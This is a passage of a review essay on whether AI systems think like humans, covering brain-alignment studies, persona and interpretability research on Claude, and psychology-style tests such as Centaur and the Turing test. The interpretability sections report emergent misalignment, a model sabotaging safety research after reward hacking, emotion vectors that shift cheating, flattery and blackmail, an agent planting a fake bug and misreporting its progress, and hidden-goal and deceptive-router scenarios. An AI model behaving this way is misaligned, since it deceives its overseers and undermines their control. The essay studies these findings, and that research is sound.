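Parra also tested whether any network of the same general design would do as well. Three control models had a similar design and were also trained to fill in missing items, but in proteins instead of text. These models did not match the brain recordings. Removing the information about word position from the language models also lowered their scores, by up to 0.4. So the match depends on having learned language and isn't just a result of fitting many numbers. But learning a language includes learning which words have similar meanings, and this might account for much of the match even if models and people process sentences differently.

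### The case for convergence

*Alignment between Brains and AI* (Shen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared 630 models with fMRI recordings of four people looking at thousands of photographs. The 594 vision models processed the photographs, and the 36 language models processed captions. The researchers measured whether the same pairs of items produce similar activity in a model and in a brain region, rather than fitting a linear map. For example, two photographs of dogs count towards alignment if they produce similar activity in the brain and their captions produce similar activity in a language model.

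Models that did better on standard tests were also more closely aligned with the brain. The correlation between performance and alignment was 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. These figures describe the trend across models, so 0.89 does not mean that language models match the brain almost perfectly. People looked at pictures while the language models read captions, so the information common to both was probably about what was in the picture, such as a dog or a beach.

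Shen and colleagues also tracked some models during training and found that alignment rose before performance did. In a family of language models called Pythia, alignment levelled off after about 10% of training, when scores on two language tests were only about half their eventual maximum. Shen and colleagues suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards higher ability. This order is weak evidence for that, since a model might learn rough similarities of meaning first just because they are easier to learn. To show that brain-like representations are necessary, someone would have to prevent a model from forming them and see whether its performance still improved.

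It is also unclear whether the trend would continue in much more capable systems. López-Cardona and colleagues think that, on balance, larger and better models match the brain more closely, but their review includes some studies with contrary results. When Lin and colleagues compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design and size, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Hosseini and colleagues found that a model trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched the brain almost as closely as models trained on billions.

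These studies mostly test whether models and brains carry the same information. *Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (Raugel, d'Ascoli and colleagues, 2025) tests whether they produce it in the same order. The researchers used magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings of three people who had each listened to ten hours of audiobooks. MEG measures the brain's magnetic fields and can follow changes within a fraction of a second. For each of nine layers in each model, the researchers found how long after the start of a word the brain's activity best matched that layer.

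Deeper layers of the models matched later moments in the brain recordings. Averaged over nine models, the correlation between a layer's depth and the time of its best match was 0.99. The lowest correlation for a single model was 0.85, for GPT-2 XL, the oldest of the nine. Untrained copies of the models did not show the pattern.

The pattern also depended on the model's size and how much preceding text it was given. Within the Pythia family, the correlation rose from 0.44 in the smallest model, which could easily be chance, to 0.96 in the largest. The gains from size eventually shrank, and a model with 70 billion weights did little better than one with 3 billion. A Llama model had a correlation of only 0.19 when it was given each word without context, and 0.93 when it was also given a long stretch of the preceding text. The pattern held for both surprising and predictable words, and in models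 with quite different designs.

This is better evidence of a shared procedure than a high brain score, although it comes from only three listeners. But any system that works out what a word means in context probably has to identify the word first, so two systems could go through the same stages in the same order and still do something different at each stage. When Claude and a schoolchild add, for instance, they start with the same numbers and reach the same answer but use different steps in between.

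### The Platonic representation hypothesis

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) offers an explanation of why such different systems might come to resemble each other. The paper found that as vision models and language models get larger, they increasingly represent the same things as similar, even though one kind learned from images and the other from text. It proposes that AI models are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, which it names after Plato's idea of an ideal reality behind appearances. A photograph of a dog and a sentence about a dog both depend on what dogs are like, so representing dogs accurately helps a system predict either one.

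López-Cardona and colleagues describe two pressures that could produce this convergence. Large networks tend towards simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways for them to differ. Each additional task also rules out some representations that were good enough for the earlier tasks. If the brain faces similar pressures in the same world, models should converge with brains too.

The hypothesis matters most for systems that learn less from human text than today's language models. If the resemblance comes from the world rather than from human authors, such systems might still sort things into roughly the same categories as people do. This would support Carlsmith's view that advanced AIs will probably have human concepts. But researchers disagree about whether the convergence is real.

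In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), Gröger and colleagues argued that part of the apparent convergence comes from how researchers measure it, since larger models can look more alike by chance. When they corrected for this, global similarity largely stopped growing with model size, but the models still matched on near neighbours. Two models might both represent a wolf as one of the things most like a dog, but differ in how far they place animals from furniture.

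Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction may have removed the global trend, so the question remains open. According to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), earlier comparisons of local and global similarity also changed both the scale and the kind of structure at the same time. The dispute affects the brain studies too. Shen and colleagues measured alignment with a version of the global measure whose growth Gröger and colleagues questioned, so Shen and colleagues' trend may need the same check.

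*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a philosophical objection. It accepts that models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever produces their data, but denies that this would establish a single underlying reality. This seems right, but a forecast of how AI systems will represent the world needs only the claim about convergence.

### The case against shared computation

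Yang and colleagues reasoned that if models predict brain activity because they process language as brains do, then the features that make modern models powerful, such as sensitivity to context, should improve the predictions. FastText, an older kind of model, gives the word "bank" the same list of numbers whether the sentence is about money or a river. BERT, their main model, gives it different numbers in each case. Yet FastText predicted brain activity at least as well as BERT in all three languages.

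BERT's last layer, which incorporates context, predicted brain activity better than the context-free word list that BERT starts from, and in 46 of 416 brain regions it added information that the list lacked. But these were not particularly the regions neuroscientists associate with context. The test may have underestimated how much context helps, because *The Little Prince* is a simple story and the researchers showed BERT only one sentence at a time, about 15 words on average. They chose this length partly because some earlier studies had found better matches with short contexts.

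Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model's layers mirror the order in which the brain processes speech, first in areas that handle sound and later in areas that handle meaning. If so, early layers should best predict activity in the sound areas, and deep layers should best predict activity in the meaning areas. The researchers found no such progression. For most regions, most layers predicted activity about equally well, even though the model's representations changed a good deal from one layer to the next. They think that models and brains may both encode word meanings and other regularities of natural language, and that this information survives from layer to layer.

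Jia (2026), in *Do Language Models Align with Brains?*, set much stricter conditions. To count as aligned with the brain, a model had to pass four tests:

- It had to predict brain activity better than simple baselines and a set of deliberately spoiled controls.
- It had to reproduce the pattern of relations among different parts of the brain.
- Removing one kind of information from the model, such as where sentences begin and end, had to damage the matching predictions more than others.
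- Its scores had to come reasonably close to the agreement between one brain recording and another.

One control shifts the model's activity in time so that it no longer lines up with what the person was hearing. Another replaces the activity with the same quantity of random numbers. If an altered version predicts the recording as well as the real activity does, the prediction can't depend on how the model processes those particular words. None of the 146 results passed any of the four tests, although many would have looked positive without the controls.

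Jia checked that the tests could detect a real match. An artificial signal planted in the data passed all four. Brain recordings put in the model's place passed the test of relations in one data set, but that data set supplied only 6 of the 146 results. In another data set, one person's brain did not reliably match another's, so the models' failure there is unsurprising. Jia also tested only small models, with at most 1.7 billion weights, whereas Raugel and colleagues found their clearest patterns in larger ones. Jia accepts that larger models might pass and that strict controls can remove some genuine similarity. The results are a good reason to distrust a positive brain score obtained without such controls, but they don't show that models and brains have nothing in common.

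*Cognitive Expert Language Models Better Align with the Corresponding Brain Systems* (2026) describes a different kind of control. The researchers took six versions of a model, each specialised in one area of cognition, and ranked them by how much better they predicted activity in a given brain system than in the rest of the brain. A version that predicted everything better would gain no advantage. The researchers report that the specialised versions aligned better with the matching systems, which would be hard to explain if prediction accuracy reflected only word frequency and timing.

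### Why the findings about layers conflict

Raugel and colleagues measured when the brain matches each layer of a model and found that the layers follow the order of the brain's response. Yang and colleagues instead measured where the matches occur and found no orderly progression. The scanner Yang and colleagues used took one reading every two seconds, during which a narrator may say several words, and blood flow blurs the timing further. A brain region might also do one job just after a word begins and another a moment later, so there could be a clear order in time that doesn't appear in a map of regions.

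The choice of model probably matters too. BERT reads a whole sentence at once, so its representation of a word can depend on words the listener hasn't heard yet. When Raugel and colleagues tested BERT and a closely related model, both matched the brain about as well as other models did, but their layers did not follow the brain's timing to a significant degree.

The amount of context cannot be the whole explanation, because both groups also tested Mistral 7B, which uses only the words up to the current one. Its layers followed the order of the brain's response in the MEG recordings. With fMRI, the layers differed from one another in some regions but showed no steady progression from areas for sound to areas for meaning. The difference between timing and location therefore seems more important, although context may also have contributed.

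Some earlier fMRI studies did report a progression across regions. Yang and colleagues point out that these studies defined a hierarchy in different ways, and that some compared only a model's first layer with one deeper layer. They add that recordings with more precise timing, including some from electrodes placed on the brain, have shown hierarchical effects that fMRI may miss.

### Why brain scores say little about motives

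The people in these studies were listening to stories, reading sentences or looking at pictures. A perfect brain score on such data would show that a model follows a story much as a person does, but not what the model would try to do with that understanding. A locksmith and a burglar may represent a lock in the same way but use that knowledge for different purposes. In Byrnes's terms, the studies mostly concern what the cortex learns, whereas he traces human decency to innate drives.

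The matches extend beyond the cortex. Yang and colleagues could predict some activity in the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and in the caudate and putamen, which are involved in reward. Shen and colleagues found that language models aligned especially well with the limbic system, which is also linked to emotion. But these regions presumably respond to what is happening in the story or picture. When a snake appears in *The Little Prince*, a listener may feel uneasy, and a model that represents the snake could help predict the listener's brain activity even if nothing in the model works as fear does in people.

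Among these studies, work on moral judgement comes closest to examining motives. López-Cardona and colleagues describe a study in which Meek and colleagues trained language models further on moral reasoning or directly on fMRI recordings. Neither kind of training consistently improved the models' match with the brain or their performance. Even a clear improvement would have concerned how people judge actions rather than what motivates them, since people often do things they know are wrong.

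Researchers also have little evidence about whether later training makes models less like brains. According to the same review, Aw and colleagues found that training models to follow instructions improved their match to brain recordings by 6% on average, while Gao and colleagues found no significant benefit among models of the same size. Neither result suggests that instruction training makes a model less brain-like, but such training is mild compared with the long pursuit of reward that worries Byrnes. To learn about motives from brain recordings, researchers would need to scan people while they decide whether to cheat or give up power, and compare them with AI agents facing the same choice.

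## Studies of what happens inside the models

Researchers can record the activity inside a language model while it works out a reply, alter a small part of that activity, and run the model again on the same words. If a model contains something that resembles a human motive, they can therefore test whether it affects what the model does. A brain scanner can show which regions are active while someone makes a decision, but nobody can use it to swap one of the person's thoughts for another and see whether the decision changes.

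Most of this research comes from Anthropic, which studies its own Claude models, and outsiders have checked only parts of it. Much of it relies on a theory about what a chatbot is.

### The persona selection model

The theory is the persona selection model, on which a chatbot is roughly a character that a neural network plays. Marks and colleagues do not claim to have invented it. They credit Andreas (2022), the pseudonymous writer janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and the blogger nostalgebraist (2025). It goes like this:

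1. In pre-training, the network learns to simulate a huge range of characters, including real people, fictional people and fictional robots. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job that Linda has asked him to recommend her for, it has to keep track of what each of them knows and wants.
2. Developers give it a document laid out as a conversation between a user and an Assistant. The network continues this as it would continue a play, by working out what such an Assistant would say. Even before post-training, this produces a crude chatbot.
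3. Post-training encourages some replies and discourages others. The Assistant becomes more knowledgeable and helpful, but it is still roughly one of the characters that the network could already play.
4. The traits of this character largely determine what the chatbot does.

The third step matters most for whether AI will have human motives. If it is right, post-training selects and adjusts aims that people or fictional characters already had, rather than creating a chatbot's aims from nothing. But the theory is about the character the network plays, and learning the character's motives doesn't tell us about any motives the network has, just as learning Hamlet's motives doesn't tell us about the actor's.

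### Emergent misalignment

If the theory is right, a training example teaches the network a behaviour and also gives it evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. The best-known support comes from an experiment by Betley and colleagues (2025), which Marks and colleagues describe. Betley and colleagues trained a language model on simple programming tasks in which the replies contained security flaws. Although the training was only about code, the model afterwards also expressed a desire to harm humans or take over the world.

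This is *emergent misalignment*, broad bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour. Similarly, Marks and colleagues report that Claude sabotaged safety research after Anthropic trained it to cheat on programming tasks. Narrow training can also have broad effects that don't involve bad conduct. In another experiment, a model trained to use archaic bird names gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the 1880s.

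An example with invented numbers shows how the theory explains this. Suppose the network is unsure whether the Assistant is careful, careless or malicious, and then sees it write insecure code that nobody asked for:

| Character | Belief before | Chance of writing insecure code unasked | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 90% | 1% | 18% |
| Careless | 8% | 30% | 49% |
| Malicious | 2% | 80% | 33% |

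We calculate the last column with Bayes' rule, first multiplying each character's belief before by its chance of writing the code, which gives 0.009, 0.024 and 0.016. These add up to 0.049, so the updated belief that the Assistant is malicious is 0.016 ÷ 0.049, or about 33%. A malicious character would also say malicious things about politics or medicine, so the bad behaviour spreads.

Suppose the user had asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class about security. All three characters would have written it, so the code is no evidence of which one the Assistant is, and the probabilities stay at 90%, 8% and 2%. Wichers et al. and Tan et al. (both 2025) used this idea in a method called *inoculation prompting*. They kept the bad replies in the training data but changed the users' requests to ask for them. According to Marks et al., a model trained on the same insecure code in this way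 does not become broadly misaligned. They compare the two kinds of training to praising a child for bullying and praising a child for playing a bully in a school play.

The result makes it unlikely that training on insecure code harms a model in every context. It does not prove that the network is reasoning about characters. A model that already follows instructions would need to change very little to write insecure code on request, so this training might have less effect on the rest of its behavior.

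The explanation also has a weakness, which is that its prediction depends on the invented numbers. Most insecure code comes from careless or hurried programmers. If we lower the initial belief in malice from 2% to 0.1% and add the difference to the belief in the careful character, the belief in malice rises to only about 2% after the update. The theory would then predict that a model trained on insecure code becomes careless rather than malicious, and a defender could have counted that result as a success too.

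One reply is that training uses many examples. If each counts as separate evidence, the table's probability of malice rises to about 64% after two examples and 83% after three, because a malicious programmer is more likely than a careless one to write each one. Another reply is that the flaws in the training data did not look like ordinary carelessness, because they often appeared for no apparent reason. The bird names are even harder to explain away. But these all explain known results, and the theory would be more convincing if it had predicted a surprising result in advance.

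In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), working outside Anthropic, studied the effect without assuming that characters cause it. They found that the misalignment is broad but uneven, and a model may answer some questions much worse than others. The model's internal activity in response to a question before the narrow training helped predict how well aligned its answer would be afterwards. They also varied the training schedule but found no strong case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. So something already in the model seems to shape how the misalignment spreads, as the persona theory implies, but it need not be a character. The unevenness counts against the simplest version of the theory, in which the model adopts a single villainous character in all its answers.

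### Human habits and strange mistakes

Chatbots also show human habits that nobody seems to have trained into them. When a user asked why humans crave sugar, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote about "our ancestors" and "our bodies". OpenAI's o3 sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro and to have made mistakes copying numbers off the screen. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and seemed to play worse when it did. Marks and colleagues point out that panic doesn't help win the game, so training the model to succeed probably didn't produce it. But a person in trouble might express panic, and the model learned from what people wrote.

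Some of these habits come from fiction about machines, which means human writing can give a model motives that no human has ever had. Researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with a sentence about not revealing its secret goal and let the model finish it. The model wrote that the goal was making paperclips, a standard example in stories about AI takeover. It is hard to see how post-training could have rewarded this. More likely, because the Assistant is an AI, the network gave it the sort of secret that AIs have in stories. Tice and colleagues (2026) found that adding descriptions of malign AI to the pre-training data made the finished assistant behave worse, while adding descriptions of benign AI made it behave better.

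Other behaviour does not resemble that of any character. Models have stated that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 concluded in its private reasoning that this was correct, answered that it was incorrect, then apologised and reversed itself. Zou and colleagues (2023) found strings of near-gibberish that would not persuade any ordinary person but make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

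Marks and colleagues attribute these failures to the network rather than the character. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may not know any better, and we learn little about the character's personality from the mistake. In the same way, a network that cannot count letters cannot play someone who can. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute from behaviour alone. The theory's defenders can attribute a chatbot's humanlike behaviour to the character and anything else to the network's limited abilities, so evidence from inside the network is more useful.

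### Characters inside the network

People can't interpret most of the numbers in a network's activity, so researchers often use a tool called a sparse autoencoder to break the activity down into *features*, patterns that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as sarcasm or a famous bridge. An autoencoder built for a model before post-training usually still works on it afterwards, which suggests that post-training mostly reuses concepts the network already had.

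Templeton and colleagues (2024) found features that respond when people in a text are flattering, secretive or sarcastic. When they artificially increased one of these features, the Assistant behaved the same way. Wang and colleagues (2025) studied emergently misaligned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and found a feature, which they called "toxic persona", that was more active in the misaligned versions. Increasing it made the misalignment worse, and suppressing it made the misalignment milder. In ordinary text, the same feature responds to quotations from morally dubious characters.

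This is stronger evidence for the persona theory than the behaviour is, because it identifies something character-like that existed before the narrow training and helps cause the result. It also concerns another company's model.

Lu and colleagues studied where the Assistant lies among the characters that a model can play. They found a direction in the network's activity, the *Assistant Axis*, with the Assistant near one end, close to helpful, professional human characters. When the researchers pushed the activity towards the other end, models seemed to stop identifying themselves as AI assistants. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, also made models drift away from the Assistant end without this intervention, and the models then behaved less like assistants. The same axis exists in the networks before post-training, where it seems to represent human characters who resemble an assistant.

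So the network represents the default Assistant as something like a helpful professional. But a position on this axis summarizes many traits, so two characters could share a position and still want different things. For example, a conscientious accountant and an embezzler who convincingly acts conscientious would probably sound about equally professional.

Marks and colleagues add two cautions. Features kept from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features learned later, in which case researchers would mostly find the ones that support the theory. Post-training also creates some new features. These made up less than 1% of the total in one study, but they often concern important matters, such as when to refuse a request, so their small number doesn't mean they have little effect on what the model does.

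### Emotion representations

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) looked for emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They listed 171 emotion words, such as "happy" and "desperate", and had the model write 1,200 short stories for each word about a character who felt that way. For each emotion, they averaged the network's activity over its stories, subtracted the average over all the emotions, and removed patterns also common in neutral text. The result was an *emotion vector*, a pattern of activity specific to that emotion.

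These vectors respond to what a situation means as well as to the words that describe it. When a user mentioned taking Tylenol for back pain, the vectors' activity changed as the dose rose from safe to dangerous, although only the number in the sentence differed.

To see whether the vectors affect what the model prefers, the researchers gave it every possible pair from a list of 64 activities and asked it to choose between the two. They converted the choices into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Being trusted with something important to someone scored 2465, formatting data into tables 1374, and helping to defraud elderly people 583. Activities that activated the "blissful" vector tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated the "hostile" vector tended to score low (−0.74).

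For half of the activities, the researchers then added an emotion vector while the model read about them. Adding "blissful" raised the activities' ratings by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, the model would then choose an activity it had previously chosen half the time about 77% or 15% of the time, respectively. Sofroniew and colleagues also report that emotion vectors influence how often the model cheats on tasks, flatters users or attempts blackmail.

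A pattern that changes a system's choices in roughly the direction an emotion would change a person's functions partly as a motive. The researchers call such patterns *functional emotions*. Brain scores cannot show this kind of effect.

The resemblance may not go much deeper. A person who is afraid usually stays afraid for a while, even when the conversation turns to something else. The researchers found no lasting activity of this kind for the Assistant. The vectors track whichever emotion is relevant at each point in the text, and the same vector responds whether the fear belongs to the user, a character in a story or the Assistant. The network can use earlier parts of the conversation, so it may be able to keep track of the Assistant's fear without storing it as a mood. That mechanism would differ from ours but have some of the same effects.

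The experiments also don't show whether the model feels anything. The researchers derived the vectors from stories, so they were bound to find patterns that help describe emotions. A novelist writing about a desperate man also has to work out what he would do, and can do so without being desperate.

### A workspace for reportable thoughts

Motives may also depend on how a mind organises its information. According to *global workspace theory*, the human brain does most of its work in specialised processes that we aren't aware of. Information becomes conscious when the brain makes it widely available, so that we can talk about it, reason with it and act on it. For example, we usually keep our balance without thinking, but when we choose what to cook for a guest who can't eat nuts, we have to keep that restriction in mind.

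Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for something similar in Claude. They first measured which patterns inside the network make it ready to say a particular word. Let *h* be the activity at some layer, and *z* the activity at the last layer, from which the network chooses its next word. The derivative ∂*z*/∂*h* describes how a small change in *h* alters *z*, now or later in the text. The researchers averaged this derivative over a thousand texts to get a table of numbers, *J*. Multiplying *J* by *h* and converting the result into word scores gives a list of the words the current activity disposes the model to say. Averaging picks out what the model could mention in many situations, not just what it is about to say in this one.

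The researchers then tested whether the model also uses these patterns to reason. They asked it for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The pattern for "spider" appeared inside the network, although the word was in neither the question nor the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 questions of this type, such swaps in Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced the predicted answer 70% of the time.

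Other tasks did not depend on the patterns. While the model read a passage in Spanish, the researchers replaced its pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". When asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, the model named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. When the researchers removed the ten strongest patterns at each point, across many layers, the model could still classify sentences and answer multiple-choice questions, but it failed almost completely at questions that needed several steps of reasoning. This is quite like the human division between deliberate and automatic actions, although the patterns account for less than a tenth of the variation in the network's activity.

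The comparison with the model before post-training is especially relevant to the persona theory. A user said they had taken 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and that the pain was gone. Before post-training, the strongest patterns at that point were words such as "pain" and "now". After post-training, they included "dangerous" and "WARNING", even before the user had finished speaking. So the workspace seems to exist before post-training, which then gives it the Assistant's point of view. In humans, it is much harder to separate the ability to think about something from the sense of being someone.

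Gurnee and colleagues also used the workspace to change how a model behaves. They took ten thousand partly finished tasks, added a question asking the model to reflect on its conduct, and trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to answer with ethical principles that fitted the case. They then tested it without the question. In 27 of the test cases, an AI agent had failed to find a software bug and had planted a fake one, and the model had to report on its progress. The model's average dishonesty score, where 1 is the most dishonest, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "ethical" and "honestly", the score rose to 0.22, so the model's silent use of these concepts accounts for most of the improvement. This is about the closest this research comes to finding a moral scruple that affects behavior, though the test was small and covered only one model.

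Anthropic invited comments from outside experts, including Dehaene and Naccache, two neuroscientists who helped to develop global workspace theory. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues call the discovery a landmark but list many differences between the model and the brain. They expect the brain's workspace to depend on specialised cells with long connections, while the model's is spread over units that also do other work. Signals in the brain circulate and sustain themselves, whereas signals in the model pass through the layers once for each word, so the model has to write something down and read it back to think for longer. The model also lacks a body and a lasting memory of its own past.

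The neuroscientists' first draft noted that information enters the human workspace suddenly, all or nothing, and that nobody had shown this in the model. The Anthropic researchers then fed the model mixtures of two country names. Its early layers reflected the proportions of the mixture, but from a little over a third of the way through the model, the activity settled on one country or the other. This makes the likeness to the human workspace more convincing, but a model could switch this sharply without the circulating signals that cause the switch in a brain.

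Some of the results hold outside Claude. For the external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team, independently replicated part of the work on an open-weight model, which anybody can download and examine. *J-Space*, an article on the website Hugging Face, also reproduces a small example on an open model. The article concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

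When Gurnee and colleagues removed the strongest workspace patterns, Claude's description of its own experience became flatter and more mechanical. So did its description of an imaginary person who had just opened a letter from someone they had not heard from in years. The workspace evidently helps Claude write about experience, including that of imaginary people, so its effect on what Claude writes about itself is little evidence that Claude has any experience.

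### Whether anything lies behind the character

All of this evidence is compatible with a network that has aims of its own and merely plays a human-like character. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views. On the *masked shoggoth* view, named after an alien monster in horror fiction, the network is an agent that plays the Assistant for its own inscrutable reasons and might one day stop. On the *operating system* view, only the Assistant has aims, and the network runs it the way the laws of physics "run" a person.

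On another view, called the *router* view, the network learns to choose which character to play, and its choices serve an aim that none of the characters has. Suppose a network can play Alice, whose knowledge goes up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Its developers train it to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to play an Alice who lies, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. Bob would be telling the truth, so a search for dishonest characters would find nothing, even though the system as a whole would be deceiving the user.

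The available tests do not settle the matter. Given a request for a poem about cats without the usual conversation layout, Claude Opus 4.6 continued the request as if it were part of a computer file. This is how an ordinary text predictor behaves, so it counts against a strong shoggoth view. In another test, a user was about to toss a coin to choose between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 likes (heads) and helping to poison a city's water supply (tails). The model had to continue the *user's* words, and it gave heads an 88% chance and tails 1%. Across many versions of the test, the network before post-training typically gave the two outcomes close to even chances. Either the Assistant's preferences had begun to affect text the network writes outside the Assistant's role, or the network itself had come to share them.

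Marks and colleagues give two reasons to expect the character to keep controlling the model's behavior. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities the network already has, and reusing a character is easier than learning to pursue goals from scratch. The evidence for the first reason is mixed. Guo and colleagues (2025) found that models struggle to learn encryption schemes that are rare in pre-training data, but Donoway and colleagues (2025) found that small models seemed to learn to solve hard chess puzzles from scratch.

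Much heavier reinforcement learning could weaken both reasons. Networks have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, with no human characters to draw on, so this training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona. It might do the same in a language model if developers trained the model for work that no character in human writing has done, such as directly operating machinery in hundreds of factories. Marks and colleagues did not notice their theory becoming less reliable during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but this is only their impression, and they think the theory could become much less useful.

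Reinforcement learning might also keep the Assistant but gradually change it. If leaving out an awkward fact often earns a higher score, the Assistant could gradually stop counting such omissions as lies. Useful habits, such as acquiring resources or impressing supervisors, could become goals in themselves. An Assistant that started out as a helpful professional could end up unlike anyone in human writing. People who reasoned about it as if it were human would then be wrong, even if there had never been an alien mind behind the character.

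## Experiments on how AI systems and people think

Psychologists have learned much of what they know about thinking by giving people tasks and recording their choices, response times and mistakes. Researchers can give AI systems the same tasks without seeing inside the model, so outsiders can test almost any company's system. But these tests directly measure only behaviour.

### Centaur's predictions of human choices

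Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, built Centaur, a single model meant to predict what people do in any psychological experiment that can be described in words. They took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta that anyone can download, and trained it further on 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people in 160 experiments. In some of these, people chose repeatedly between two slot machines or between two lotteries. In others, they learned to forecast the weather from tarot cards or picked the odd one out of three objects. The researchers trained the model to predict what people chose, whether or not they chose well.

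The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. For each choice, a model gives a probability *p* to the option the person actually picked, and its score is the average of −ln *p*, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44. Specialised psychology models, each designed for a particular kind of task, scored 0.56, and Llama without the extra training scored 0.58. Converted back into probabilities, these averages mean that Centaur typically gave people's actual choices about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one experiment.

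Centaur also predicted people's choices in tasks that were not in its training data. It still did better than the specialised model when a familiar experiment about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets. In a game with three options, which the training data did not include, Centaur scored 0.42, where lower is better. The specialised model scored 0.98, hardly better than the 1.10 expected from random guessing.

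Llama's own score may be a better guide to how human-like AI systems will be, because developers don't normally tune their systems to imitate participants in experiments. Llama had no special training for these tasks, yet it predicted people almost as well as models that psychologists had designed for the purpose. But a model can predict people without acting like them, so Binz and colleagues had Centaur take part in three experiments. In a slot-machine game, it earned about as many points as people did (54.1 on average, compared with 52.8), and like them it tended to try the machine it had less information about. The researchers note that many current language models do not explore in this way, so learning from human text evidently doesn't give a model every human habit.

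### Why prediction is not explanation

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions whether reproducing people's behaviour shows that a model shares the mechanisms behind it. The commentary *Centaur: A model without a theory* raises a similar objection, although it praises the data set as a valuable resource. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also discusses the limits of prediction as explanation. Binz and colleagues partly agree, saying that the next step is to turn Centaur into a theory.

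One of their own results supports the critics. People chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. DeepSeek-R1, another language model, produced the hypothesis that people count the positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break a tie. The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted correctly and this rule didn't, and found that people sometimes sided with a more reliable expert against the majority. They replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of the two considerations. The new formula fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did, scoring 71.7 to Centaur's 72.5 on a measure where lower is better. A short formula and a network with 70 billion weights presumably work very differently, so we can't judge from accuracy alone which of them is more like a person. Centaur was still useful, because its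 predictions helped the researchers find what the first rule had missed.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested whether Centaur needs to understand the task at all. They took the four tasks on which it had done best and changed its input in three ways:

- They removed the instructions but kept the description of what happened in each round.
- They removed everything except the participant's choices, leaving a bare list of key presses.
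- They replaced the instructions with an order to answer J every time, whatever else the text said.

Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks, both without the instructions and with the misleading instruction. With only the key presses, it beat them on two. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur relies on superficial patterns in the data, such as whether a participant tends to repeat or alternate responses, and does not truly understand the instructions. They add that this doesn't invalidate the general approach.

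The misleading instruction is a weaker test than it looks. Centaur has to predict the choices of participants who never saw the instruction. A sensible reader of the transcript would soon notice that they were ignoring it and would stop predicting J. The result with bare key presses is harder to dismiss. It suggests that some of Centaur's advantage comes from people's habits of pressing keys, which have little to do with how they solve the problem. Those habits can't account for all of the advantage, though, because Centaur did significantly better with the original text in every comparison.

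### The Turing test

In 1950, the mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test in which a judge exchanges messages with a person and a machine and decides which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Dolan (2026) reports in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans* that each judge chatted with both for five minutes. If judges couldn't tell them apart, they would pick the machine as the person half the time.

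Participants in a Turing test by Jones and Bergen chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 as the human 73% of the time and a Llama model 56% of the time. Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who knew internet slang. Without this persona, their scores fell to 36% and 38%. The researchers later extended the conversations to 15 minutes with 205 new participants, and GPT-5 still scored 59%.

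GPT-4.5's score is too high to be a simple measure of how human it is. Judges picked it as the human over real people almost three times out of four, so they must have been relying on misleading signs. According to Dolan, they tended to treat small typing mistakes, gaps in knowledge and an informal tone as signs of a human. A model can produce all of these on purpose. If it claims not to have an answer it could easily give, it sounds human even though it is behaving very unlike a person. ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, won 23% of the time, so even a program with almost nothing in common with a mind can sometimes fool a judge.

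Passing the test therefore shows that a model can imitate casual conversation for up to 15 minutes if someone tells it what sort of person to play. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen says the models may be less able to work out for themselves what would make them seem human. We would expect this if a network can play many characters, as in the persona selection model.

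### Learning an unfamiliar game

Language models can easily imitate conversation because their training data contains so much of it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which designs tests of general intelligence, tried to find tasks that nobody could have learned from data. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes small games played on a grid of coloured squares. The player gets a few keys and no instructions, and has to work out both the rules and the aim. The games contain no words or numbers and require only basic ideas that people acquire early in life, such as that objects persist and can collide.

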